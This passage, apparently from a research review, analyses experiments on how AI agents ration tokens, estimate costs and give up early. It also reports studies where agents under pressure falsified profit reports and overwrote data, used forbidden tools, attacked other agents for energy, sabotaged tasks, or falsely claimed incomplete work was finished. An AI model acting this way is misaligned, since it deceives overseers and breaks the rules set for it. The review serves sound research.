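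Building at first sight is front-loading, but it can still be reasonable planning. On these sequences, an agent that builds when a type appears for the second time earns 43.0 points on average, compared with 34.6 for building at first sight. But Wang and Xu made some types much more common than others and ensured that a rare type appeared among the first three tasks. For an agent that considers every mix of frequencies equally likely, they calculate that waiting earns 37.0 points and building immediately earns 36.7. An agent that didn't know how the sequences were designed therefore had almost no reason to wait. The stronger finding is that the same model followed different policies on identical sequences, even though the best policy was the same.

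A further test with Haiku comes closer to measuring the effect of the cap itself, because it varied the number of tools allowed. The table shows how often Haiku built a tool on seeing a new type while it still had budget:

| Tools allowed | Colored balls | Code required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 100% |

In the abstract version, Haiku was choosier when it had fewer tools to use up, consistent with the optimal thresholds. When it had to write code, the size of the budget made almost no difference.

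Wang and Xu then deducted points for each tool, with similar results. With three tools allowed, raising the deduction from 0 to 24 points reduced first-sight building from 22.7% to 5.7% in the abstract version, but left it near 100% when Haiku had to write code. Haiku's choices in the abstract version were still far from optimal. At 24 points per tool, an agent could break even by building almost nothing, but Haiku waited longer and then built tools anyway, losing about 33 points per sequence.

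Wang and Xu used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful choices, to train the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on the colored balls, the abstract version of the task. Its rate of first-sight building fell from 74% to 6%. This change carried over to coins in a treasure chest and arrows in a quiver, but not to numerical problems (62% before training and 69% after), required code (76% and 67%) or working scripts (91% and 95%). None of the last three differences is statistically clear. The comparisons for numerical problems and required code are also unreliable because the model often gave no decision. When the task required code, this happened on 46% of turns before training and 73% after.

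This result shows that a model can learn when to save in a game without saving when it writes tools. It comes from one attempt on one fairly small model, so such training might still transfer in other cases. Wang and Xu suspect, but didn't test, that coding models learn to build immediately because they train on unrelated problems, where a tool made for one is useless for the next.

### Why agents leave budget unspent

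In the same experiment, GPT-5.4-mini often used too little of its budget. On the numerical problems, where it only had to claim a type, it claimed nothing in 17 of 24 runs, although an unused claim was worth nothing at the end and even a late one would have earned a point. A general tendency to hoard can't explain this, because the model used all three of its choices in every run on the colored balls.

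When GPT-5.4-mini had to build working scripts, it built none in 13 of 24 runs. Here it could also try to answer by hand, and in one run it commented, "here I'll just calculate directly since it's simple", although Wang and Xu had checked that the models could hardly solve these problems without a script. In that run, at least, the model seems to have misjudged the difficulty rather than saved scripts for later.

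Two runs described in *R³-Bench* also ended with budget to spare. In one, DeepSeek-Chat used 1,618 of its 5,065 tokens on six coding problems and solved two. It misread the rules of a third, which it could solve when given that problem alone, and submitted a complete but wrong program. Because it treated that problem as finished, it had no reason to spend more tokens on it.

In the other run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to arrange a set of letters into a palindrome. It noted that its answer left out some letters, but the rule requiring it to try every problem kept it from continuing. When it was free to return, it had one command left and nothing else to use it on, but it wrote, "I'll keep my current answer." The optimal threshold at that point is zero, so the agent should have used the command on any improvement it thought possible. It stopped early despite knowing about both the error and the spare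 command, so misjudged difficulty is a poor explanation.

A larger budget doesn't always improve the result, so leaving some of it unspent can also be harmless. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 programming problems and one budget of credits for tokens, hints and tests. Agents saw their remaining credits on every turn and had to stop when the credits ran out. Halving the usual 20 million credits lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 13.2 to 8.3. Doubling them left the score at about 13.0, so leaving the extra credits unspent would not have been hoarding.

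GPT-5-Codex was more cautious in the same contests. It tried fewer problems than Gemini and solved nearly all of those it tried. It usually scored lower, but its best score was 29, compared with Gemini's 19. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it could have solved more problems and lost points by being too cautious. One high score is weak evidence for this. Agents also had a reason to save credits, because ties went to the agent that had used fewer.

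### Paying for expensive evidence

Each question in *EcoAgent-Bench* has its own stated budget, and agents choose between sources that use different amounts of it. Searching local documents uses 18 units, reading one uses 22, a wider web search uses 70, and a deep-research tool uses 260. An agent can exceed the budget, but the question then counts as a failure even if the answer is correct.

On the 115 questions that require deep research, the full route to the answer uses about 322 units of the budget. A good planner trying to reach the answer would skip the research with a budget of 202 and always do it with a budget of 370 or 644. GPT-5.4 almost never did it, choosing the research on 0%, 0.9% and 2.6% of the questions at the three budgets, respectively.

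Indifference to the budget fits this behavior better than hoarding, because unspent units can't be used on another question. Thrift is also unlikely, since GPT-5.4 used no tool in 64% to 79% of these runs, not even the 18-unit search. Misjudged difficulty probably explains some of the runs, since on easier questions GPT-5.4 often answered from memory and was right only about a quarter of the time. But on 45 of the 115 questions in the main test, it recognized that it lacked evidence and declined to answer, without ever using the research tool that would have supplied it. It may also not have realized what that tool could find.

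A budgeting mistake contributed in at least one case. GPT-5.4 had 480 units to find out which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. It used 228 on local and web searches and then gave up with 252 left. The deep research it needed required 260. A planner given that figure in advance would have stopped searching while it still had enough units.

On the easier questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's needless purchases of deep research rose from 1.4% with budgets of 90 and 240 units to the 19.4% mentioned earlier with 480. Only the largest budget covers the 260-unit price, so the extra purchases began when Gemini could afford them. This is a change of strategy in response to the budget, unlike GPT-5.4's nearly constant refusal to buy. The purchases are wasteful under the benchmark's objective, which subtracts a cost for every unit spent, and for any operator who pays for the units. But if leftover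 units are worthless, an agent that doubts its answer has good reason to spend them on checking.

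## Experiments on estimating cost and giving up early

An agent can plan around a cap only if it can roughly estimate how many resources the rest of its task will use. If its estimate is too low, it starts work it can't finish, and if it is too high, it may give up on work it could have finished. Researchers have found both errors, mostly in experiments that asked models about their own token use and did not vary the cap.

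### What coding runs cost

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified four times each. On average, a model's most expensive run on a task used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and they report that runs on the same task can differ up to 30-fold in total tokens. Even a perfect forecast of a task's average cost would therefore often be far from the cost of a single run.

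Extra spending rarely led to success. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Models also generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under 500,000 for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. The researchers suggest that models can't recognize when a task is beyond them, although harder tasks may also need more work.

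The researchers let each agent inspect the code with its usual tools, but told it to estimate how many tokens it would use to fix the bug instead of fixing it. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for the text that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation. Every model underestimated its token use, especially for the text it would have to read.

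Some models also used many tokens to make the estimate. Estimating took under 6% as many tokens as the task itself for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Sonnet 4.5, but more than twice as many for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Under a token cap, those last two could have used up the budget before starting work.

### Estimates during a task

An agent learns more about how many tokens a task will take as it works, so in *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues asked for a new estimate at every step. They recorded an agent doing a task without a budget constraint. They then showed the same model the record up to a given step, along with its token use so far and a cap, and asked whether the task could still succeed within the cap. The model answered with a lower and an upper bound on the tokens still needed, or with "impossible". Because the questions came after the run, the answers couldn't affect how the agent worked. *BAGEN*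 therefore tests whether agents know enough to plan, but not whether they would use that knowledge.

The researchers tested five models on four kinds of task. Two had fixed token caps, 2,500 for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 3,500 for questions that required searching. The other two were fixing software bugs from SWE-bench and running a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage.

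Lin and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.35 between skill at a task and awareness of its cost, but they are inconsistent about what they measured. One passage links success to how often the bounds contained the true cost, and another links it to how well models judged whether they could finish. They also mention 20 pairs of models and tasks, but the warehouse task has no success rate, which leaves 15. For those 15, their published results give a correlation of about 0.44 between success and how often the bounds contained the true cost. Without Qwen3-235B, which had the lowest success rate on all three tasks, the correlation drops to about zero. Among the other four models, those that did better at a task were not better at estimating its cost. On the search questions, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 75.8% of the time, but only 23.1% of its bounds contained the true cost.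 Sonnet 4.6 succeeded less often (71.1%), but 36.5% of its bounds contained the true cost.

The models' predictions were consistently too optimistic. In all 20 pairs, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that would fail, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth. A failing agent usually keeps spending until something stops it, so a model that doesn't predict the failure will also underestimate the cost.

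Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, found similar overconfidence when they asked models for ranges that should contain a task's true token use 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 52.7% of the time before the task began and 77.0% during it. A small statistical program trained on past runs made better estimates once a task was under way. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the program's average error during the task was 80,000 tokens, compared with 126,000 for the model's own estimates. Before the task began, the errors were much closer, at 144,000 tokens for the program and 152,000 for the model.

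A model that states a poor estimate may still have the information to make a better one. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used the internal states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict, with partial success, how much of a reply remained. But they studied single replies, whose length doesn't depend on what a tool returns.

### What stopping early saves

A simple use of these estimates is to end a run as soon as the model answers "impossible". Lin and colleagues calculated from their recordings that this would save between 28% (Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens in failing runs. It would lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some answers of "impossible" were false alarms. The results varied greatly by task:

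| Task | Tokens saved in failing runs, lowest to highest model | False alarms, all five models |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0% to 19% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 15 |
| Software bugs | 7% to 51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 545 |

The warehouse case produced the largest savings and nearly all the false alarms. It is also the most artificial, because the researchers set the targets and budgets so that exactly half of the recorded runs would miss them. The results for software bugs are a better guide to what an operator might save.

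These savings leave out the cost of asking, which can exceed them. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) included that cost when it tested separate models as judges that checked coding agents every three steps and stopped runs that seemed likely to fail. With a GPT-5.6 Luna agent on SWE-bench Verified, each of three GPT-5.6 judges raised the cost per solved task, by 8% to 117%. Claude Opus 5, the best judge at recognizing failure, stopped 32% of a Sonnet 4.6 agent's failing runs and only 4% of its successful ones, but it still raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

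Liang and colleagues trained a much smaller model on finished runs, and it cut the cost for the GPT-5.6 Luna agent by 4.5%. It stopped only 5% of failing runs, but its checks cost almost nothing. On harder tasks it saved up to 31%, but it also stopped 8% of the runs that would have succeeded. Early stopping can therefore reduce the total cost, though it may not if a large model is asked at every step, as in *BAGEN*.

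### Training a model to estimate

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate costs in Sokoban. Its accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90% after it learned from examples with correct answers. Its cost bounds improved less, containing the true cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after further training that rewarded narrow, correct bounds.

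The 47% that the researchers describe as a ceiling depends on how narrow the bounds have to be. A version trained to give very wide bounds reached 97%, although the middle of its range was typically off by more than the true cost. The full method also scored higher on other tasks, with 57% on search questions and 78.5% on warehouse costs. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score when estimating costs on another, so an agent would probably need new training for each kind of work.

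### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

Context anxiety is the opposite problem, in which a model cuts its work short because it believes, often wrongly, that it is running out of tokens. The AI company Cognition coined the term to describe how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved in its coding agent. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tried to measure it with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks take at least 4,095.

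Six models had to list every move in a single reply. They had no tools, so they weren't working as agents. Each reply had a hard limit at the provider's maximum length (60,000 to 128,000 tokens), but the prompt didn't mention it. The experiment used 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks, and produced 1,585 usable answers.

A judge model then read the reasoning before each answer and looked for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. Igbinedion and colleagues used these statements to separate failures in which the model gave up from genuine errors:

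| Model | Failures from giving up | Genuine errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

Models that expressed worry overestimated the length of their answers by 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the tokens needed leads models to give up. Among answers by the same model to puzzles of the same size, those that expressed worry were correct 15.3 percentage points less often. Correct answers that expressed worry were also about 2,300 tokens (54%) longer.

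### Whether worry about length caused the failures

The token estimates are weak evidence for that explanation. The researchers showed the model its finished answer and asked how many tokens it contained, excluding the reasoning. This measures how well a model counts existing text, and a model could do that badly yet still judge correctly, before starting, whether an answer would fit.

Giving up could also cause the overestimate, because a model that gives up writes a short answer. If models tend to guess too high for short texts and too low for long ones, those that gave up would appear to overestimate even if the estimate did not affect their decision. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found a similar pattern in estimates of running time. The small model OLMo3-7B predicted 1.8 times the actual duration for easy tasks, but only 0.4 times for very hard ones.

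Some of the worry was also justified. Igbinedion and colleagues write that even the 12-disk answers fit within the limits, but by their own figures, the two Claude models use about 25 tokens per move and would need roughly 102,000 tokens, well over their limit of 64,000. Puzzles of this size account for about a third of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, so it may have been right to give up in nearly half of the cases where it appeared to do so needlessly. The other models use about 13 tokens per move and need about 53,000. That fits within the 60,000-token limit for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, but leaves little room for reasoning if reasoning counts toward the limit.

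The labels are also uncertain. Three people checked 50 reasoning records. The automatic judge had flagged 21% of the records they considered free of worry and missed 20% of those they thought showed it. The three agreed with each other only moderately. The large gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is probably real, but the exact percentages are not reliable. The judge also flagged remarks about length rather than decisions to stop, so some failures in the "giving up" column may be attempts that went wrong after such a remark.

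Part of the drop in accuracy follows from the definition of giving up, since a model that gives up always fails. The effect on length didn't recur in a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, where correct answers with signs of worry were shorter than those without.

Most importantly, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of budgets. Each model's token limit stayed the same while the puzzles got longer, so the number of moves and the share of the limit a solution needed rose together. Giving a model the same 10-disk puzzle with stated limits of 30,000 and 120,000 tokens would separate the two.

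Researchers had already disagreed about this puzzle for the same reason. *The Illusion of Thinking (2025)* reported that reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, far below their limits, and often made their first wrong move early in the solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking (2025)* attributed the failures to the required format. Models that could write a program to print the moves did very well with 15 disks, using under 5,000 tokens. Igbinedion and colleagues required a full list, which ruled out this shorter solution. A coding agent can often write a script instead of listing every step, so it may have less reason to give up.

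### Training away the worry

Igbinedion and colleagues also trained a seventh model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions whose reasoning showed no worry about length. They report that this cut the behavior by more than half. When they trained it only on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers, the rate of worry fell from 28% to 12% with five disks and from 63% to 34% with seven.

Accuracy improved much less, rising from 76.7% to 83.3% with five disks (two more puzzles out of 30) and from 3.3% to 6.7% with seven (one more). On the longer puzzles, training mostly replaced giving up with long failed attempts, some of which reached 38,000 tokens, so an operator who pays for tokens might prefer the model that gave up.

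A comparison model trained on all correct solutions, including those that expressed worry, and its accuracy with five disks fell to 46.7%. Removing those solutions therefore made a difference on the puzzle. It made less difference on the smallest grids of the shortest-path task, which neither model had trained on. Accuracy on those grids rose from 3.3% to 30.0% with the filtered examples and to 23.3% with all of them.

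### Stopping early and carrying on too long in newer agents

Newer agents with tools also stop while they have budget left. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated business tasks of increasing size and allowed more tool calls for larger tasks. In some failed runs, the agent submitted a final answer when it had met under a quarter of its goals and still had more than half its calls left. These runs made up 2.4% of failed runs with a final answer at the smallest task size and 54.0% at the largest.

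This pattern fits context anxiety, but the researchers didn't measure how many tokens or calls the agents thought they had left. The software also summarized long conversations, so in the larger tasks an agent might have stopped because it had lost track of its goals.

Agents that stop early don't always report that their work is incomplete. In *BABA-Bench (2026)*, which tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, 71% of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished. Only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 32% came from runs that had not achieved everything required. The action limit is an unlikely cause of these unreported omissions because the agents had so many actions left.

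Other tasks produce the opposite result. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which uses long command-line tasks, 79% of unresolved runs ended because time ran out, and early exits were much less common. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made coding tasks impossible without outside help, for example by blocking changes to the files. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent saw enough evidence to know that it was stuck, usually within the first ten steps or so. In 33.5%, it still used all 80 steps it was allowed.

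When the researchers gave the agent an acceptable way to stop, a tool for asking a person for help, the share of runs that used up the cap fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Without the tool, many agents had evidently carried on because they had instructions to complete a task and no clear way to hand it over, not because they misjudged their chances.

### Why models are too optimistic in one study and too pessimistic in another

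The results of Lin and colleagues and of Igbinedion and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Igbinedion and colleagues found overestimates only among the answers that showed worry, and underestimates among the rest. Lin and colleagues didn't sort runs this way, so a minority of their runs could also have produced overestimates. In addition, one study tested estimates of how much an unfinished task would still cost, while the other tested estimates of the length of a finished answer.

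The type of task probably matters too. A model can calculate before its first move that a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi will take 4,095 moves. Much of the work of fixing a bug comes from failed tests and repeated edits that the agent doesn't expect. One would therefore expect agents to be too optimistic about tasks with hidden setbacks, and to give up too soon on long, repetitive tasks whose length they can see.

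The same model can underestimate some costs and overestimate others. GPT-5 underestimated its token use in Bai and colleagues' coding tasks, but when Garikaparthi asked it how many seconds various tasks would take, its typical estimate was six times too high. Operators therefore can't correct an agent's estimates by multiplying them all by the same number.

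## Experiments that pair scarcity with a harmful way out

An agent that takes a risky shortcut can harm other people, whereas one that misjudges its budget mostly wastes tokens. Few of the experiments so far gave agents a chance to take such a shortcut. Agents that ran short could guess, stop or overspend, but they usually had no forbidden tool to use and no other agent to take resources from.

Several studies offer the agent a harmful option, but they create scarcity in different ways. Some enforce a cap, so the agent can't continue once the resource is gone. In others, the agent only reads that time, money or computing power is running out, and can carry on as before. Such messages are easier to set up than caps but, unlike caps, they mix scarcity with other pressure. A message about a deadline, for example, also suggests that somebody badly wants the task finished.

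Four of the studies can be ranked roughly by how closely their setups resemble a real cap. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the furthest from one, since it threatened an agent with dismissal. Next, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) sent agents messages about shortages that weren't real. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed agents in a simulated world where they died if they ran out of energy. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a token budget, because every token an agent wrote used up energy.

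| Study | What ran short | What the agent could see | What happened when it ran out | Harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Nothing the agent used | The threat of dismissal | Not applicable | Reporting false profits |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Time, money or computing power, in messages only | The messages | Nothing | Using a forbidden tool |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Energy, spent by moving or staying still | Its remaining energy | The agent died | Killing another agent for its energy |
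| Hansen and colleagues | Energy, spent by writing tokens | Its remaining energy and the price per token | The agent shut down until another agent donated energy | Making a job worthless to others |

### A threat of dismissal

Lu and colleagues gave four models the job of reporting a company's yearly results to its board. They told the models that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal and that their work might not be fully monitored. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. Each model did the whole job five times. None of the 40 reports on profitable years was false, but 31 of the 60 reports on loss years claimed a profit that didn't exist. In 23 cases the model also overwrote the original data.

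This is serious misconduct, but it is not evidence about budgets, because the losses were the company's and the agent had nothing to ration. The models also had bad news to hide in the loss years, so comparing those years with profitable ones doesn't isolate the effect of the threat either.

### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* is much larger, with 5,874 tasks made by combining 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure. In each scenario, the agent has a job in a high-risk field and two tools that could complete its task, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would cause. The tools are simulated, so they can't cause real harm.

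Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, with an explanation that the fault is in the software behind the tool, not in the agent's request. The agent can finish only by using the forbidden tool. It can declare that it is giving up, but that doesn't end the run.

The agent first has up to 12 turns without any pressure. It then receives up to 12 increasingly intense messages urging it to finish, with up to 12 turns after each, so a run can last 156 turns. The early messages are automated notices, and later ones come from increasingly senior people, up to top executives. If the agent gives up, it gets the next message early. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or gets through all the messages without using it.

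On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of runs before any message arrived, and in 46.9% by the end. Individual models differed enormously:

| Model | Before any message | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so they had not misunderstood the rule.

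### What the shortage messages contributed

Three of the six kinds of pressure concern scarcity, although the financial messages describe the company's losses and not a limit on what the agent can spend. The other three concern weaker oversight, threats to the agent, and rewards. The average scores by the end were close together:

| Pressure | What the messages describe | Runs in which the agent used the forbidden tool |
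|---|---|---|
| Financial | Growing losses for the company | 49.0% |
| Resources | Less computing power and memory, costlier tools | 48.2% |
| Weaker oversight | Less monitoring and a lower chance of getting caught | 48.2% |
| Time | An approaching deadline | 46.4% |
| Self-preservation | Plans to restrict or replace the agent | 45.3% |
| Power | Promises of influence and recognition | 42.8% |

The scarcity messages don't stand out from the other categories, although they would be expected to if scarcity had a special effect. The categories also overlap. In one published run, the messages shortened the deadline from about seven weeks to 96 hours and also lowered the stated chance of detection from 60% to 9%. The agent, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, mentioned both before it used the forbidden tool.

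*PropensityBench* doesn't enforce the shortages it describes. At the highest intensity, a resource message can say that the agent has only one tool call left, but the tools stay available. The limit of 12 turns per message is real, but an agent that reaches it just gets the next message. The benchmark therefore shows what agents do when they are told resources are scarce and the permitted route is blocked, but not what they would do under a tight, enforced cap if the permitted route still worked.

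The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% also exaggerates the effect of the messages. The later figure counts every run in which the agent ever used the forbidden tool, including before the first message, so it can't be lower than the earlier one. The agents also had up to 13 times as many turns in which to break the rule, which could raise the figure without any pressure. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) found that agents planning trips satisfied fewer of their constraints when runs went beyond 50 steps, even though nobody had pressed them to hurry.

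Extra turns can't fully explain the rule-breaking, though, and the messages clearly had some effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in about 4% of runs during its first 12 turns. It did so in another 27% after the first message, when it had at most 12 more turns. GPT-4o usually broke the rule immediately after a message arrived.

It is less clear that the mentions of scarcity in these messages caused the increase. The first message is the mildest, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about 11 points of the 28-point increase came right after it. An agent that had stopped trying might have started again after any message that asked it to finish. Sending some agents neutral messages at the same points would test this, much as Nabi and colleagues used a neutral sentence to test their budget announcement. The scenarios in *PropensityBench* include neutral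 messages, but the main comparison doesn't use them.

Small changes in wording had large effects elsewhere in the benchmark. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, while keeping the explicit warning about its consequences, raised the average from 46.9% to 64.2%. The figure for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Models this sensitive to a name may respond differently to a real shortage than to a message about one.

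An agent whose only goal was to finish the task would also have reason to use the forbidden tool once it concluded that the safe one was blocked, however much time or money it had. Scarcity matters more when the safe route works but takes longer, as in the earlier example, where a careful fix needs five calls and the agent has four.

Jiang and Tang list time limits and step budgets among the things that put agents under pressure, but their main experiments create pressure with rules that conflict with the task. For instance, an agent may have to arrange a trip that requires a flight while following a rule against flying. Like *PropensityBench*, these experiments test what agents do when complying means failing the task, not how they use a limited budget.

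### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple programs gather food on a grid, for agents that ran on eight language models. The agents could see their own energy at every step. Moving used two units and staying still used one. An agent that ran out of energy died and left the simulation.

In the harshest version, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They could explore, share energy or attack. An attack killed the other agent and transferred its energy to the attacker. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

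These percentages appear to come from only six trials per model, so they are less precise than they look. They are all multiples of one sixth, and the reported spread also fits six trials. GPT-4o's 83.3% would then be five attacks in six trials.

The experiment also lacks a matching version with plenty of food, so it can't show how many of the attacks were due to scarcity. In a separate simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked occasionally. The instructions listed attacking as an available action, so the attacks broke no rules. The instructions also gave the agents no goal, whereas an operator's agent would normally have a task and some restrictions.

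Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the instructions reduced GPT-4o's attacks from 83.3% of trials to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to none. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it faded when the model was told it was in a game. But energy was equally scarce in both versions, so the result also shows how much the behavior depends on the description of the situation. With six trials per version, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the added sentence had no effect.

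In the study's other prominent result, task compliance fell from 100% to 33% because agents faced poison, not because they were saving energy. The agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. In one version the path was safe, and in the other it crossed a poison zone that, according to the instructions, would soon kill anyone who entered.

| Model | Compliance, safe path | Compliance, poisoned path |
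|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

The time limit was the same in both versions, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of budgets. Refusing may have been sensible, because an agent could reasonably expect to die before it reached the treasure. GPT-4.1, which always complied, made less than half as much progress north on the poisoned path as on the safe one.

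Energy in this world also differs from a token budget in that agents used it up by moving and staying alive, but not by thinking. They therefore never had to choose between careful reasoning and survival.

### When thinking uses up the budget

Hansen and colleagues removed that difference. Their simulation contains five agents, each running on a different model with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. In each of 30 rounds, an agent can try to answer an exam question for a reward, donate energy to another agent, or do nothing. Before choosing, the agents recommend actions to one another. All the text they write, including their reasoning, uses energy:

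energy used = 0.015 × tokens written × √(model size in billions of parameters)

A model with 4 billion parameters uses 0.03 units of energy per token, and one with 9 billion uses 0.045. A correct answer earns 200 units on an easy question, 500 on a medium one and 800 on a hard one. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward. A reward of 200 units covers about 6,700 tokens for the smaller model and 4,400 for the larger one. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down, and only a donation can restart it.

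This is a hard budget that the agents can see and replenish, much like the one in the survival model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues. The instructions also included the amount of energy each token used. The goal was to maximize the agent's own energy in one setting and the group's total energy in the other.

With the individual goal, the three smallest models survived all 30 rounds in all five runs. The 8-billion-parameter model lasted 14.0 rounds on average and the 9-billion-parameter model 5.2. In another version, every model used units at the same low rate of 0.015 per token, and none shut down.

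That second version allows a useful check. If the agents were rationing their thinking, they should have written more when tokens became two to three times cheaper. Dividing the energy each agent used per round by its price per token gives a rough answer:

| Model | Tokens per round, price rises with size | Tokens per round, same low price for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4,200 | 4,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 3,500 | 3,700 |
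| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,800 | 7,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10,000 | 10,200 |

The agents wrote almost exactly as much at either price. The largest model kept writing about 10,000 tokens per round even though this shut it down after about five rounds. The agents also took about the same risks, with hard questions making up 38% of their attempts in both versions. These models may be unable to control how long they reason, so larger ones could respond differently. But this is fairly direct evidence that an enforced, visible token budget can fail to change how an agent works, even when running out shuts the agent down.

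The condition that Hansen and colleagues call scarcity is a weaker test of a tighter budget, because it offered six questions per round instead of 12 but did not change the token price. With the individual goal, the three smallest models again survived every round. The 8-billion-parameter model lasted 9.2 rounds, down from 14.0, while the 9-billion-parameter model lasted 7.2, up from 5.2. The paper's text states that both larger models lasted fewer rounds, but its own figures contradict this for the largest. The share of hard questions fell from 38.1% to 32.8% with the individual goal and rose from 36.1% to 38.9% with the shared one, so the models did not become generally more cautious or riskier in their choices.

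Agents did use less energy per round when there were fewer questions, by 16.5 units with the individual goal and 18.5 with the shared one. Roughly half of the first reduction and most of the second came from writing less while deciding what to do. Agents may have written less to conserve energy, or because a list of six questions takes less thought than a list of 12. The second explanation seems more likely, given the results when each token used less energy.

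Averages like these could hide gambling by agents that were almost out of energy, which is when the theory predicts it. The published results don't compare each agent's choices at high and low energy, which would be necessary to detect it.

### Why sabotage was rare

In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to sabotage a question so that nobody earned anything from it. Only the 8-billion-parameter model did this, and only with the individual goal. It sabotaged four questions across all five runs, which was 8% of its actions.

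Sabotage couldn't relieve the scarcity, so we can't conclude from this experiment that scarcity doesn't make agents harmful. Pressing the sabotage button used up the agent's turn and earned it nothing. The agent's goal was to maximize its own energy, not to have more than the others, so an agent that planned well and had no scruples would not have pressed it. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, by contrast, an attack gave the attacker energy. The sabotage version also had the usual 12 questions per round, so no version combined fewer questions with the option of sabotage.

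The agents behaved selfishly in less obvious ways. When given the individual goal, they more often recommended the same question to several other agents without choosing it themselves. Agents that followed the recommendation would have to share a reward. Some agents also asked for donations. Hansen and colleagues see this as a possible sign of strategic communication, though the bad recommendations may also be careless.

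The stated goal changed behavior more than the number of questions did. With the individual goal and the usual 12 questions, no agent donated energy. With the shared goal, the agent running on Gemma4-E4B spent 29% of its actions donating, mostly to the two large models that kept running out of energy. That agent shut down in two of five runs with the shared goal, but never with the individual goal. An agent can therefore use up its budget without planning poorly, if it is instructed to put the group ahead of its own survival.

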